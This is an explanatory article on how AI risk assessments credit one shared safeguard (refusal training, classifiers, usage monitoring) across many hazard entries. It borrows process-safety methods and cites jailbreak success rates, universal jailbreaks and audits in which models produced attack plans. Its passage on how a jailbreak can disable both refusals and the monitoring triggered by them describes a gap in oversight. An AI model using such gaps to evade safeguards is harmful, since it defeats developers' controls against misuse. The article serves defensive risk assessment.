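# Crediting one shared safeguard against many hazard entries in AI risk assessments

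## What it means to credit a safeguard against a risk

A risk assessment is a written account of the harms a system could cause, how likely and severe each one is, and what the people responsible for the system do about it. Engineers record most of this detail in a list called a hazard log or risk register. Companies that build large AI models now publish similar documents when they release a model, covering harms such as biological weapons and cyberattacks instead of fires and collisions. These documents list many more harms than safeguards, so one safeguard is often the main defence against many harms, and the assessment may count the same protection many times.

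### From a hazard to a closed entry

The UK Ministry of Defence publishes a procedure for hazard logs, *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), on ASEMS, its safety guidance site. The procedure uses a defence standard's definition of a hazard log as a "continually updated record of the Hazards, accident sequences and accidents associated with a system". The log covers conceivable accidents as well as those that have already happened.

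A risk entry is one line of such a log and deals with one hazard or one misuse scenario. The risk register described by NZTA, New Zealand's transport agency, has a typical set of fields: a reference number, a summary of the hazard and its causes, the possible consequences, a likelihood, an inherent risk rating, a list of safety controls and a residual risk rating. The inherent rating is the risk before any controls are in place, and the residual rating is the risk that remains once the controls are working. The credit is the difference between the two ratings, which is the reduction in risk that the assessor attributes to the safeguards in that entry.

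The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Hazard Log Template* shows the credit less plainly. It starts with the mitigation measures already in place and a "current level of risk" that takes them into account, then adds further measures and a revised level. Readers can see how much the further measures are expected to reduce the risk, but it is harder to tell how much the existing ones contribute, because no column gives the risk without them. The New Zealand layout is therefore more useful for judging how heavily an assessment relies on one safeguard.

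Under the ASEMS procedure, the project team identifies a hazard, works out the sequence of events that would lead from it to an accident, and evaluates the risk of that sequence. The team then records the agreed mitigation, assigns each control measure an owner, who must put it in place, and checks whether other hazards already in the log are linked to this one. No single person owns the hazard, because a hazard usually has several controls of different types. An AI company that followed the same rule would make one team responsible for a safeguard that many hazard entries depend on.

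The last stage is closure. In British safety practice, the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and someone with authority must record the argument that it is. ASEMS recommends keeping a hazard "open", and treating the ALARP argument as provisional, until the team has confirmed that every mitigation is satisfactorily complete. Its example is a hazard whose mitigation is an operating procedure that nobody has written yet. By the same rule, an AI risk entry that relies on a monitoring system still in development should stay open, however good the design looks. Closed entries stay in the log with their justification, so that later readers can see who decided what and why.

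Closing an entry therefore means that the safeguards it names are in place and that somebody has accepted the residual risk, not that the harm has become impossible.

Public documents about AI models rarely follow this layout column by column, but they contain the same kinds of information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable public model, names three catastrophic scenarios for cyber misuse: a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international financial systems. A reviewer can treat each scenario as a risk entry in a hazard log and ask how bad it would be with no safeguards, which safeguards the developer credits, and what risk is left.

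### Four kinds of safeguard

Most safeguards in AI risk assessments are one of four kinds, which act at different points between a person signing up for a service and using it to do harm.

Access controls act first, before the user types anything. They limit who may use a model or one of its capabilities, for example through identity checks or a list of approved organisations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that advanced cybersecurity work with the model would at first be open only to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.

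Refusal training takes effect inside the model as it answers. The developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests, usually including disguised ones, so that it also learns to resist jailbreaks (prompts worded unusually to get past a safeguard). The resulting behaviour is part of the model, so it is present wherever the model is used.

Classifiers are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the model, that screen its inputs or outputs and block some of them before the user sees a result. In a post on the cyber safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some harmless requests as a safety margin.

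Usage monitoring tracks what accounts do over time, during use or afterwards, and leads to warnings, bans or referrals. It can't take back an answer that a user has already read, but it can stop a project that needs many answers. OpenAI relies on this to guard against biological weapons. Its system card treats a single response that gets past one layer as a lesser concern, on the hypothesis that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with problems across many steps.

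OpenAI and Anthropic name nearly the same safeguards. For cyber misuse, OpenAI describes layers of model refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats, along with restricted access. Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading developers' safeguards, describes similar common practices: training models to refuse, catching harmful outputs before they reach the user, and finding and banning malicious users.

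### Why the same few safeguards keep coming back

The same safeguards recur across entries because they act on the whole model or the whole service, while assessors write a separate entry for each harm.

Anthropic's post illustrates the mismatch with a list of nine prohibited cyber uses, including ransomware and other destructive attacks, digital sabotage of power or water systems, data theft, malware development, and attacks on the backbone of the internet. The harms and victims differ, so a careful assessor would give most of these uses their own entry. A ransomware gang, for example, needs different skills from a saboteur of water systems and does different damage. But Anthropic intends its cyber classifiers to block all nine uses, so every entry would name the same safeguard.

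OpenAI's system card has the same structure. The company writes that its safeguards "share important design elements" across the biological, chemical and cybersecurity domains, and it describes the common elements once. It keeps the threat scenarios separate, with three detailed ones for biological and chemical weapons at the capability level the safeguards now address, four more in preparation for the level above, and the three for cyber misuse.

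Crediting one safeguard in several hazard entries is efficient and not in itself an error. A sprinkler system protects both the kitchen and the archive, so it belongs in the fire assessment for each room. If a safeguard reduces the risks of both ransomware and data theft, leaving it out of either entry would make that entry false. Hazard logs in older industries allow for this. Under ASEMS, reports from the log should show which controls relate to which hazards and accidents, and the procedure does not restrict a control to a single hazard.

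A safeguard may not cover every hazard entry that credits it, and a shared name can hide this. AISI notes that some safeguard components, such as additional monitoring models, may cover only one category of request. It often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. Anthropic lists fraud and scams without a cyber element as outside the scope of its cyber classifiers, although separate classifiers block some activities on that list. So two entries that both credit "classifiers" may rely on one system, on two, or, worse, on a system that doesn't cover the second harm at all.

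The one-harm-at-a-time format loses the connections between entries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the technical side of the field, argues more broadly that current methods which examine capabilities in isolation fail to capture the interactions between factors. A shared safeguard is a simple example of such an interaction. If a classifier that guards against two otherwise unrelated harms stops working, both can become more likely at the same time.

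### Two practices that share the name "double crediting"

People use "double crediting" or "double counting" for two different things, and the difference matters for almost everything that follows.

Assessors can credit a single safeguard in many entries, as in the nine cyber harms above, or twice within the same entry under two names. The second practice is an arithmetic mistake, and the process industries have documented it well.

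Those records come from the years after the December 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour ignited. British regulators asked fuel storage companies for a layer of protection analysis of their tanks. In this method, the analyst multiplies the frequency of a starting event, such as a gauge failing, by the failure probability of each protective layer. This is valid only if the layers fail independently. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined fifteen of these studies, seven of them in detail, and found that many failed to show independence. Often the same level sensor or controller appeared to be part of more than one layer. Analysts also counted low staffing on site twice, first to lower the probability that anyone was in the danger area and again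 to lower the probability that someone would die.

A follow-up paper, *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011), describes a study in which one operator read the tank gauge and a second confirmed the reading by dipping the tank. The company claimed an error probability of 0.001 for each operator and multiplied the two to get one failure in a million. But two people who work together on the same site tend to make related mistakes, and according to the official guidance, a second check may in some cases add nothing to the first. If it added nothing here, the company's combined figure was too low by a factor of a thousand, even if 0.001 was right for one operator. Chambers and Pearson thought 0.001 was itself optimistic and unjustified.

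An assessor can easily make the same mistake with an AI model by counting one safeguard twice under different names. OpenAI's system card describes adversarial training, which hardens a model against jailbreaks, as part of the training that teaches Astra not to produce disallowed content. Suppose the assessor lists "refusal training" and "adversarial robustness training" as two safeguards in one entry, gives each a failure probability of 5% per attempt, and multiplies them to get 0.25%. If both names refer to the same trained behaviour, the right figure is still 5%, and the entry understates the risk twentyfold. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) concludes more generally that stacking ten safety techniques provides no additional protection if their failures are perfectly correlated.

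A less obvious version of this mistake occurs when the description of the hazard already implies that the safeguard has failed. One of the Buncefield-era studies took failure of the tank gauge as its starting event and then claimed credit for an alarm that depended on the same gauge. The AI equivalent would be an entry that starts from "an attacker jailbreaks the model", takes its frequency from the number of successful jailbreaks, and then credits refusal training, which must already have failed for those jailbreaks to succeed.

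Safeguards can also partly overlap. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it has assessed as higher risk, so the extra strictness helps only when an earlier process has identified the right account. Developers can try to reduce such overlaps. OpenAI reports that it trains Astra's refusals on biological topics separately from its classifiers and offline measures to "decorrelate" them, though testing is needed to show how well this works.

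A reviewer can find double crediting within an entry by reading that entry closely, and can correct it by removing or reducing one of the credits. When an assessment credits one safeguard in many entries, each entry may be correct on its own, so any problem would be visible only to someone who considers the entries together.

### Twenty entries and one safeguard

A hypothetical assessment has twenty risk entries, each for a different harm. Each entry has exactly one serious attempt a year, and a successful attempt does one unit of harm. The unit can be anything, as long as it is the same for all twenty entries. Without a safeguard, every attempt succeeds, so each entry's inherent risk is one unit a year.

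All twenty entries credit the same single safeguard, with a failure probability of 5% per attempt. Nobody has credited it twice within an entry. The assessor's calculation for each entry is

residual risk = 1 attempt a year × 0.05 × 1 unit of harm = 0.05 units a year.

The assessor credits the safeguard with 0.95, which leaves 0.05. The assessor judges 0.05 acceptable for a single entry, confirms that the safeguard is running, and closes the entry. The assessor then does the same for the other nineteen entries.

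The 5% is a round number for illustration, but it is roughly comparable to figures that developers publish. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, so it did not refuse 8.5%. The share of test prompts that a model does not refuse may differ from the chance that the safeguard fails in a real attempt, so a real entry would need an argument for estimating one from the other.

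Even in the made-up case, "5%" is ambiguous. It could mean that the safeguard misses one attempt in twenty, more or less at random, so a failure on one entry doesn't change the chance of failure on the next. Or it could mean that the safeguard stops everything in most years, with a 5% chance each year that someone defeats it outright, perhaps with a universal jailbreak (one reusable technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests), in which case all twenty attempts succeed. Under either reading, the assessor would write 0.05 in every entry and close all twenty. That leaves open what the total risk of the closed entries is, and whether it depends on which reading is true.

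## Listing every entry that relies on the same safeguard

The twenty-entry example has only one safeguard, so it is easy to count the entries that rely on it. This is harder in a real assessment, because assessors sort entries by harm, and several teams may have written them, possibly using different names for the same safeguard. To find the shared safeguards, a reviewer has to regroup the entries by the safeguards they rely on.

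### Building the table

The reviewer needs a table with one row for each risk entry and one column for each safeguard. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) keeps similar information for its Risk Map, a public catalogue of AI security risks and safeguards, which the security field calls "controls". Each control has a field listing the risks it addresses. Software builds cross-reference tables from those fields and checks that they are consistent.

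The reviewer first gives each hazard entry its own row in a table. The row records the entry and every safeguard it names, copied in the assessor's own words with a page number. Changing the wording at this stage is a mistake, because nobody could later check why two safeguard names were combined into one column.

Several rows can also describe the same hazard. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance on generative AI from the US standards institute, defines twelve risks, and a footnote suggests sorting them into technical failures, misuse and effects on society. Data privacy falls into all three groups. An assessor who wrote a separate entry for each group could list privacy three times, although it is largely one hazard, and every privacy safeguard would then appear to address three hazards.

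Next, the reviewer merges different names for the same safeguard. For example, "safety training", "refusals" and "model alignment" often all refer to refusal training. To check whether two listed safeguards are the same, the reviewer can ask the people who run them whether they could switch off one and leave the other working. If they couldn't, the two count as one safeguard and get one column.

Two columns with identical ticks may represent one safeguard or two, so they are worth checking. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and mitigations for them, contains two such pairs. The first is human approval for an AI agent's actions and restrictions on an agent's use of tools once untrusted data has reached it. Both mitigations apply to the same three attack techniques, and a company could satisfy both with a single approval prompt, in which case it has one safeguard.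 The second is permission settings for privileged agents and for agents that act for a single user. Both apply to the same seven techniques, but they concern different kinds of agent, so a company that runs both kinds may well need both.

Some names cover more than one safeguard and need splitting instead. An older version of MITRE's catalogue describes control of access to production models as checking users' identities and monitoring their queries. The identity checks are an access control and the query monitoring is usage monitoring, so each needs its own column.

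Some safeguards are separate but share a component. Identity checks and account bans may both depend on one account system, and live monitoring and later investigations may both depend on one logging pipeline. Either safeguard in a pair can fail alone, so the reviewer keeps both columns and adds a third for the shared component, with a tick in every row that depends on it. CoSAI's mapping of controls to parts of an AI system is a useful start, but it lists general parts such as model storage, so the assessor still has to add the specific systems the company runs.

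Shared components can be hard to spot when the safeguards sound unrelated. ATLAS lists "guidelines", which are written instructions to the model, and model alignment as separate mitigations. In several places the guideline is an instruction to refuse unsafe requests. This works only if the model follows the instruction, which it learns to do in training. A jailbreak that overrides the model's training may therefore defeat both mitigations.

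Each cell should be marked credited, not credited or unclear. CoSAI (2025) leaves some fields empty in its links to outside frameworks, and an empty field can mean either uncertainty or no clear match. In a safeguard table, that ambiguity would hide the entries that most need checking. For example, an entry that credits "classifiers" for fraud should stay unclear until someone establishes which classifier covers fraud.

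For each column, the reviewer can then count the entries that cite the safeguard and the entries that cite no other. The second count is usually more urgent, because those entries have no credited defence while the safeguard is down. The reviewer cannot tell from either count whether the safeguard deserves its credit, or how far total risk would rise if it failed.

### Six entries, four names and two safeguards

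The hypothetical assessment below has six entries and names four mitigations: "safety training", "model refusals", "usage monitoring" and "abuse detection". The reviewer learns from the teams concerned that the first two names refer to the same trained behaviour, and the last two to the work of one team that reviews accounts.

| Risk entry | Mitigations as the assessor named them | Refusal training | Usage monitoring |
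|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | safety training, model refusals | yes | no |
| Sabotage of a water system | safety training, usage monitoring | yes | yes |
| Theft of customer data | model refusals, abuse detection | yes | yes |
| Biological weapons | safety training, model refusals, usage monitoring | yes | yes |
| Chemical weapons | model refusals | yes | no |
| Impersonation fraud | usage monitoring, abuse detection | no | yes |
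| **Entries that cite the safeguard** | | 5 | 4 |
| **Entries with nothing else** | | 2 | 1 |

Under the original names, no mitigation appears in more than four entries, and only the chemical weapons entry relies on a single one. After the duplicate names are merged, refusal training appears in five entries, and three of the six entries have just one safeguard. The ransomware and fraud entries each listed one safeguard under two names, which made it look like two layers of defence. Their arithmetic also needs checking, in case the assessor multiplied two failure probabilities for the same safeguard.

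Suppose the reviewer asks how the monitoring team chooses which accounts to review, and learns that it looks only at accounts whose requests the model has often refused. A jailbreak that stops the refusals would also keep the team from reviewing the account, so the three entries with two safeguards could lose both at once. The fraud entry doesn't mention refusal training but also depends on it, because without refusals nobody would review the account. All six entries therefore depend on refusal training, although the table ticks it for only five, and the reviewer should record it as a shared component.

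### How common the pattern is in public documents

Public catalogues give some idea of how often one safeguard serves many entries, although the numbers depend heavily on the counting rule.

Version 2026.07 of ATLAS contains 101 attack techniques and 77 sub-techniques, which are narrower forms of a technique. The counts below come from its "mitigates" links, each connecting one mitigation to one technique or sub-technique. The middle column counts every link. The right-hand column counts each technique once, whether the links are to the technique itself, its sub-techniques, or both.

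| Mitigation in ATLAS 2026.07 | Techniques and sub-techniques (of 178) | Techniques after folding (of 101) |
|---|---|---|
| AI red team | 33 | 16 |
| Guardrails | 23 | 20 |
| Telemetry logging | 18 | 10 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 9 |
| Guidelines | 8 | 8 |

Guardrails are filters, including classifiers, on a model's inputs and outputs. Telemetry logging records those inputs and outputs. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Under the first rule, the red team has ten more links than guardrails, and under the second it has four fewer. The order changes because many of the red team's links go to several sub-techniques of the same attack. Either rule is defensible, but readers can learn very little from a count unless the reviewer states which rule produced it.

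In ATLAS, guardrails apply to about a fifth of all techniques after folding, and every technique that has model alignment or guidelines as a mitigation also has guardrails. But ATLAS entries are steps in an attack, and some, such as reading a company's published research, happen where no filter could intervene. The share of entries relying on one safeguard could easily be higher in an assessment of misuse harms, where nearly every entry involves somebody asking the model for help.

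The list also depends on which version of ATLAS is used. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than ten mitigations. They also report a move to monthly releases. Guardrails had six linked techniques in the older version and has 23 links now. MITRE created the red team mitigation on 21 July 2026, so a count from the month before would not have included it.

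Google's *Controls*, an undated web page from its Secure AI Framework, sets 24 controls against 15 risks. Here one link is one control paired with one risk. Sixteen controls name particular risks, which makes 40 links. Seven more carry the label "All", which makes another 105 once a reader writes them out, and the last has the label "Will vary". So 105 of the 145 links, or 72%, come from controls such as risk governance and incident response, which apply to everything. If the reviewer includes them, every risk has at least eight controls. If the reviewer leaves them out, six of the fifteen risks have exactly one:

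- Application access management is the only specific control for denial of service and for reverse engineering of a model.
- Adversarial training and testing is the only one for model evasion and for insecure model output.
- Secure development tools are the only one for tampering with a deployed model.
- Agent permissions are the only one for insecure integrated systems.

The second count is more useful. It follows the same rule as Google's *Risks*, which omits assurance and governance controls from its mapping because they should apply to all risks. CoSAI's November 2025 document (version 1.0) lists the same fifteen risks, with one slightly renamed, but a count for Google's catalogue may not hold for CoSAI's.

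Other catalogues have the same structure. *Input threats*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists monitoring, rate limits and model access control once for the whole group of input attacks. RAND lists one control, restricting a language model's access to networks and internal services, for four entries from OWASP's risk lists.

Anthropic's 2026 post on Claude Fable 5 lists nine prohibited uses and nine groups of high-risk dual-use activity, such as exploit development and escapes from virtual machines. If each prohibited use and each dual-use group counts as one entry, a single set of cyber classifiers serves eighteen entries. It is harder to tell how many of those entries have no other safeguard, because Anthropic doesn't say which groups each of its other safeguards covers. Anthropic expects to block requests in the nine dual-use groups until it has better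 controls for limiting access to "known good actors", so a reviewer should be slow to credit access control as a safeguard for those nine entries.

The ten threat scenarios in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra would make ten rows, but the number of columns is uncertain. Although OpenAI's safeguards share design elements, that isn't enough to put them in one column, because two classifiers with the same design may still be separate systems.

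### What a link in a catalogue means

These counts don't measure risk reduction. A link in a catalogue means that somebody thinks the control is relevant to the risk. It doesn't show how often the control works or whether a particular company has it.

In a mapping for ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, MITRE (2022) identifies "potential effects" that controls could have if an organisation tailors, implements and uses them properly, and calls those effects "testable hypotheses". MITRE words its notes in ATLAS with similar caution. In one, it writes that telemetry logging "can help identify" whether sensitive data has left the system.

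The older copy of MITRE's data tags its links "almost-certain". The tag can't be a measurement of how likely a mitigation is to work, though it could be misread that way, because the same tag appears beside both vulnerability scanning and developer training.

The same caution applies to NIST's guidance. In its April 2024 draft, NIST planned to host the document online so that organisations could search its suggested actions by keyword and risk. These risk tags work like index entries. Thirty actions under one tag would mean that NIST has plenty of advice on the subject, but an organisation that had carried out none of them would be no safer.

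An assessor who copies links from a catalogue into a hazard log has a list of candidate safeguards. Each one counts as a safeguard in the table only when somebody can identify the system or the people that carry it out.

### Mistakes to look for

Progress reports should give the number of distinct safeguards and the number of entries that rely on only one. The most common temptation is to count ticks instead, but that total can rise when nobody has built anything. The six-entry assessment mentioned mitigations twelve times but contained only two safeguards. Adding "safety training" to the fraud entry would have raised the total to thirteen. If that tick were accurate, it would belong in the table, but it would show only that one more entry depends on refusal training.

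A related mistake is to count every control linked to a risk as a separate layer of defence. CoSAI suggests using its mapping to see which risks have multiple layers of defence, but this is reasonable only after merging the controls that rely on the same safeguard. In ATLAS, the technique that covers misuse of an agent's tools has at least twelve mitigations. Three of them are permission settings, one each for privileged agents, single-user agents and shared tools. If a company runs all three through one permissions system, a single failure in that system could disable them all.

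Lists of safeguards also include policy documents. One of Google's seven "All" controls is to publish security and privacy policies and education for employees. Such a policy may be worth having, but a document alone doesn't stop a harmful request. If the policy requires a second person to approve access to a dangerous capability, the approval step is the safeguard, and the reviewer should list that step and check that people follow it. A policy should not get a column if nobody can say how it would change what happens to an attacker.

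Red teaming needs similar treatment, even though it has 33 links in ATLAS. In its note on jailbreaks, MITRE advises teams to use successful attacks to improve guardrails, guidelines, alignment and monitoring. The protection then comes from the improved guardrail or the retrained model, which already have their own columns. An assessor who lists red teaming beside them as another layer credits the same improvement twice.

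## Deciding how much credit each entry may take

Once the table shows which entries rely on a safeguard, the assessor has to decide how much risk it removes in each. The same figure may not be right for every entry. Process engineers have rules for setting these figures, and most of the rules also apply to AI.

### What process engineers ask of a safeguard

In layer of protection analysis, the method used in the Buncefield studies, the analyst multiplies the failure probabilities of a plant's safeguards. Wrongly including even one safeguard can make a dangerous plant look safe, so engineers restrict which ones the analyst may count. Safeguards that qualify are called independent protection layers.

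GE Digital's *Safeguards and IPLs*, a manual for software that runs these analyses, gives a default checklist, and a safeguard must meet every item to qualify. It must be specific, which means it detects the particular hazard and acts to stop it. It must be independent of the cause, so that the initial failure can't also disable it. Engineers must be able to test and verify it. It must be available at least 90% of the time and cut the risk at least tenfold.

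GE Digital's example is a low-level alarm on a vessel that separates liquid from high-pressure gas. A controller already monitors the level and closes a valve if it drops too far. The alarm counts as a layer because its connections and hardware are separate from the controller's, somebody can routinely inspect it, and an operator responds to it. Its probability of failure "on demand", meaning each time the plant needs it, is 0.1. For an AI safeguard, the equivalent is a failure probability per attempt.

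Engineers also limit how often a layer may count. Kenexis, a process safety consultancy, says an analyst may credit a safety instrumented system (the sensors, logic units and switches that shut a plant down automatically) only once per scenario. It criticises one study of a drum that could overfill and send liquid into a compressor. The team listed four shutoffs, for high liquid level, vibration, motor current and pressure, and claimed that each cut the risk by a factor of 1,000, or a trillion in all. But all four acted through one motor starter and, with one possible exception, one logic unit. High pressure wasn't a sign of an overfilled drum, and the sensors were simple switches that could justify a factor of ten. Kenexis puts the real reduction at a factor of 100 at most, so the team overstated its protection by a factor of at least ten billion.

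An AI developer could repeat this mistake by counting an entry's four classifiers as four safeguards when they are sensors in a single safeguard, because they all rely on one component to block the reply.

The limit applies within a single scenario. Twenty AI entries can each credit the same classifier once and stay within the limit, but the assessor can still get the total for those entries wrong.

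### Applying the tests to AI safeguards

An entry that credits a classifier for a harm it doesn't cover fails the test of specificity, as the pressure switch did.

Whether a safeguard is independent of the cause depends on how the assessor words the entry, as with the one that started from a successful jailbreak and then credited refusal training. If an entry starts from "an approved customer uses the model to write malware", the assessor can't credit the approval process, but if it starts from "a criminal applies for approval in order to write malware", the assessor can, with some failure probability. Either wording is fine as long as the frequency matches it, which means counting approved customers who turn to malware for the first and criminals who apply for the second. Establishing that a safeguard is independent of the entry's other safeguards requires testing them together, since two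 safeguards with different designs can still fail on the same prompt.

Dependability means that the safeguard is available when needed. *Are Your Credits Worthy?* (Lay, Long and colleagues, 2012), written by staff of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes a chemical reactor that had an emergency cooling supply in case its main cooling failed. When the main cooling did fail, plant staff found the emergency supply disconnected, and minutes later the reactor exploded and killed four workers. An assessor who had looked only at the design would probably have given that supply full credit.

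AI services have outages too, and the arithmetic is unforgiving. If a classifier misses 5% of harmful attempts while it is running and is offline 5% of the time, its failure probability per attempt is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975,

nearly double the tested figure. That assumes attackers don't know when it is offline.

A safeguard can also change without anything breaking. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has a benchmark called BioTIER with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio notes that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Between early October and early November 2026, most models' results were flat, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. SecureBio also reports, in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness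 with BioTIER*, that refusals of hazardous prompts by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% in the three months when the team was finishing the paper, because Google had added refusals at the level of the programming interface. That change was an improvement, but an assessor who quoted the older figure would still have been describing an outdated version of the safeguard, and the next change could weaken it. A credit therefore needs a test date and a rule for when it expires.

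A safeguard is auditable only if a test can confirm that it works. Lay and colleagues describe a site where operators tested the emergency shutoff valves on a chlorine railcar every day by pushing the button meant to close them, but nobody checked that the valves had closed. Corrosion had built up inside, and when a hose failed, the valves stayed open and a large amount of chlorine escaped beyond the site. A dashboard that shows a classifier is running has the same flaw if nobody sends harmful test prompts to confirm that the classifier blocks them.

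Testing only the complete system can also hide a layer that isn't working. SecureBio tested several configurations of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that every configuration with full production safeguards refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused them. The classifiers therefore accounted for nearly all the refusals on that task, and an entry that credited refusal training as a second layer would have been wrong. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task, even without the classifiers. The older GPT-6 Astra hadn't shown the problem, which is a good reason not to carry a credit from one model version to the next.

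Lay and colleagues also don't count a maintenance programme as a safeguard. An annual audit of the programme may not count either, because they had seen audits that verified inspections on only about 1% of a site's process equipment. A developer's routine for retraining classifiers after each new jailbreak is maintenance and, like red teaming, gets no credit of its own.

### One safeguard, different strengths

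Developers work harder to prevent some kinds of misuse than others, which can make a single model much harder to jailbreak for some requests than for others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by Davies's team at AISI, which looks for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that let a user carry out a harmful process over many interactions with the model. On one model, the team took about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes to find one for other harmful requests. Davies attributes this thirtyfold gap to targeted investment by the company. More capable models tend to be only slightly harder to jailbreak, so an assessor shouldn't expect the gap to close by itself as models improve.

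Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and it isn't a failure probability. His team has jailbroken every model it has tried, so the safeguard failed on both kinds of request, though one took more effort to break. An assessor can't convert thirty times the effort into a credit without knowing how much effort real attackers would make. The comparison is still reason enough not to copy the biological figure into the other rows.

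Auditors have also succeeded outside biology. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) summarises covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. In spring 2026 the office tested each of the four platforms on one of two scenarios, a home-made bomb meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electricity grid. All four produced feasible plans in under 12 hours. This shows that an entry for bombs or grid attacks needs its own evidence. The office ran no biological scenario, so the tests can't show whether safeguards hold better in one domain than another.

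The most current public figures by domain come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website where the security company Gray Swan publishes tests of new models. Two of its benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold when someone seeks help with chemical or biological weapons. Each covers 54 models and uses both single-message and multi-message jailbreaks. Gray Swan draws the attacks from the Arena, its public competitions for red-teamers, and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The result is the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards.

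For GPT-6.2 Astra that chance is 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons. Both are low, but an assessor who tested only the chemical entry and copied the result into the biological one would record about half the real failure rate. GPT-6.2 Sol, also from OpenAI, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon also broke more often on biological requests, by smaller margins. Developers have strong reasons to invest in both of these neighbouring domains, so neither rate is a guide to how often a model would break on fraud requests.

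Gray Swan has some commercial ties to the industry it measures. It does private evaluations for AI companies, and Gray Swan (2026) announced that it had developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes models as well as chips. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control. The results show no obvious favouritism towards Nvidia. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, an Nvidia model did worst of all on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes.

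Safeguard strength also varies with the model and its settings. For some request categories, AISI measured a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two leading models and none for two others. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports tests in which 88% of multi-message attacks succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and roughly half as many with it on. A usable credit therefore specifies the model version, settings and domain for which the safeguard was tested.

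### What it costs to copy one figure into every row

The twenty-entry assessment gives a rough idea of the price. With 5% in every row, its total is 1.0 unit of harm a year.

Now suppose that the 5% came from tests on four entries, and that the safeguard really fails 40% of the time on the other sixteen. The total is

4 × 0.05 + 16 × 0.40 = 0.2 + 6.4 = 6.6 units a year.

The assessment understates the risk by a factor of 6.6, although every test result in it is correct. The sixteen untested entries account for 97% of the actual risk. Halving the failure rate on the four tested entries would reduce the risk by 0.1 units a year, while halving it on the other sixteen would reduce it by 3.2. Readers can't see this difference in the written assessment because all twenty rows look the same.

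A strict process engineer would give the safeguard no credit in those sixteen entries, because a 40% failure rate reduces risk only 2.5-fold and the checklist requires a tenfold reduction. The recorded total would then be 4 × 0.05 + 16 × 1 = 16.2 units, which overstates the risk. Overstating risk seems better than understating it for an entry nobody has tested, but once somebody has measured the 40% failure rate, there is no reason to ignore it. The tenfold threshold makes sense in a plant where engineers can buy another valve. For AI misuse, weak safeguards may be all there is for some harms, so an assessor can credit the measured reduction and mark the entry as poorly protected.

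Until the tests exist, the assessment should give the full range, from 1.0 unit if the tested figure holds everywhere to 16.2 if the safeguard does nothing outside the tested entries. Showing such a wide range may persuade someone to pay for the tests.

### From one attempt to a year

So far each entry has had exactly one attempt a year, so the rate per attempt and the rate per year were the same. Real attackers try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

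1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The value of p is 0.014 for GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical figure. With fifty attempts in a year, the chance is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. The next table applies the same calculation to the three models.

| Model | Chemical: one attempt | Chemical: at least one success in 50 | Biological: one attempt | Biological: at least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
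| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

An assessor who entered 1.4% as a yearly probability would understate the risk by a factor of 36. Even a yearly figure of 5% is hard to meet, because at 1.4% per attempt the chance of at least one failure passes 5% on the fourth attempt. To stay at 5% over fifty attempts, the safeguard could fail only about once in a thousand attempts.

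When a single answer could cause the harm, the chance of at least one success is a suitable figure. When every success adds more harm, the expected number of successes is better, here 50 × 0.014 = 0.7 a year. Some harms need many successes, and an attacker who needed ten separate breaks to finish a weapons project would have almost no chance of getting them from fifty independent attempts, each with a 1.4% chance of success.

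All of this assumes the attempts are independent. There are good reasons to doubt that, some of which mean the true risk is higher and some lower.

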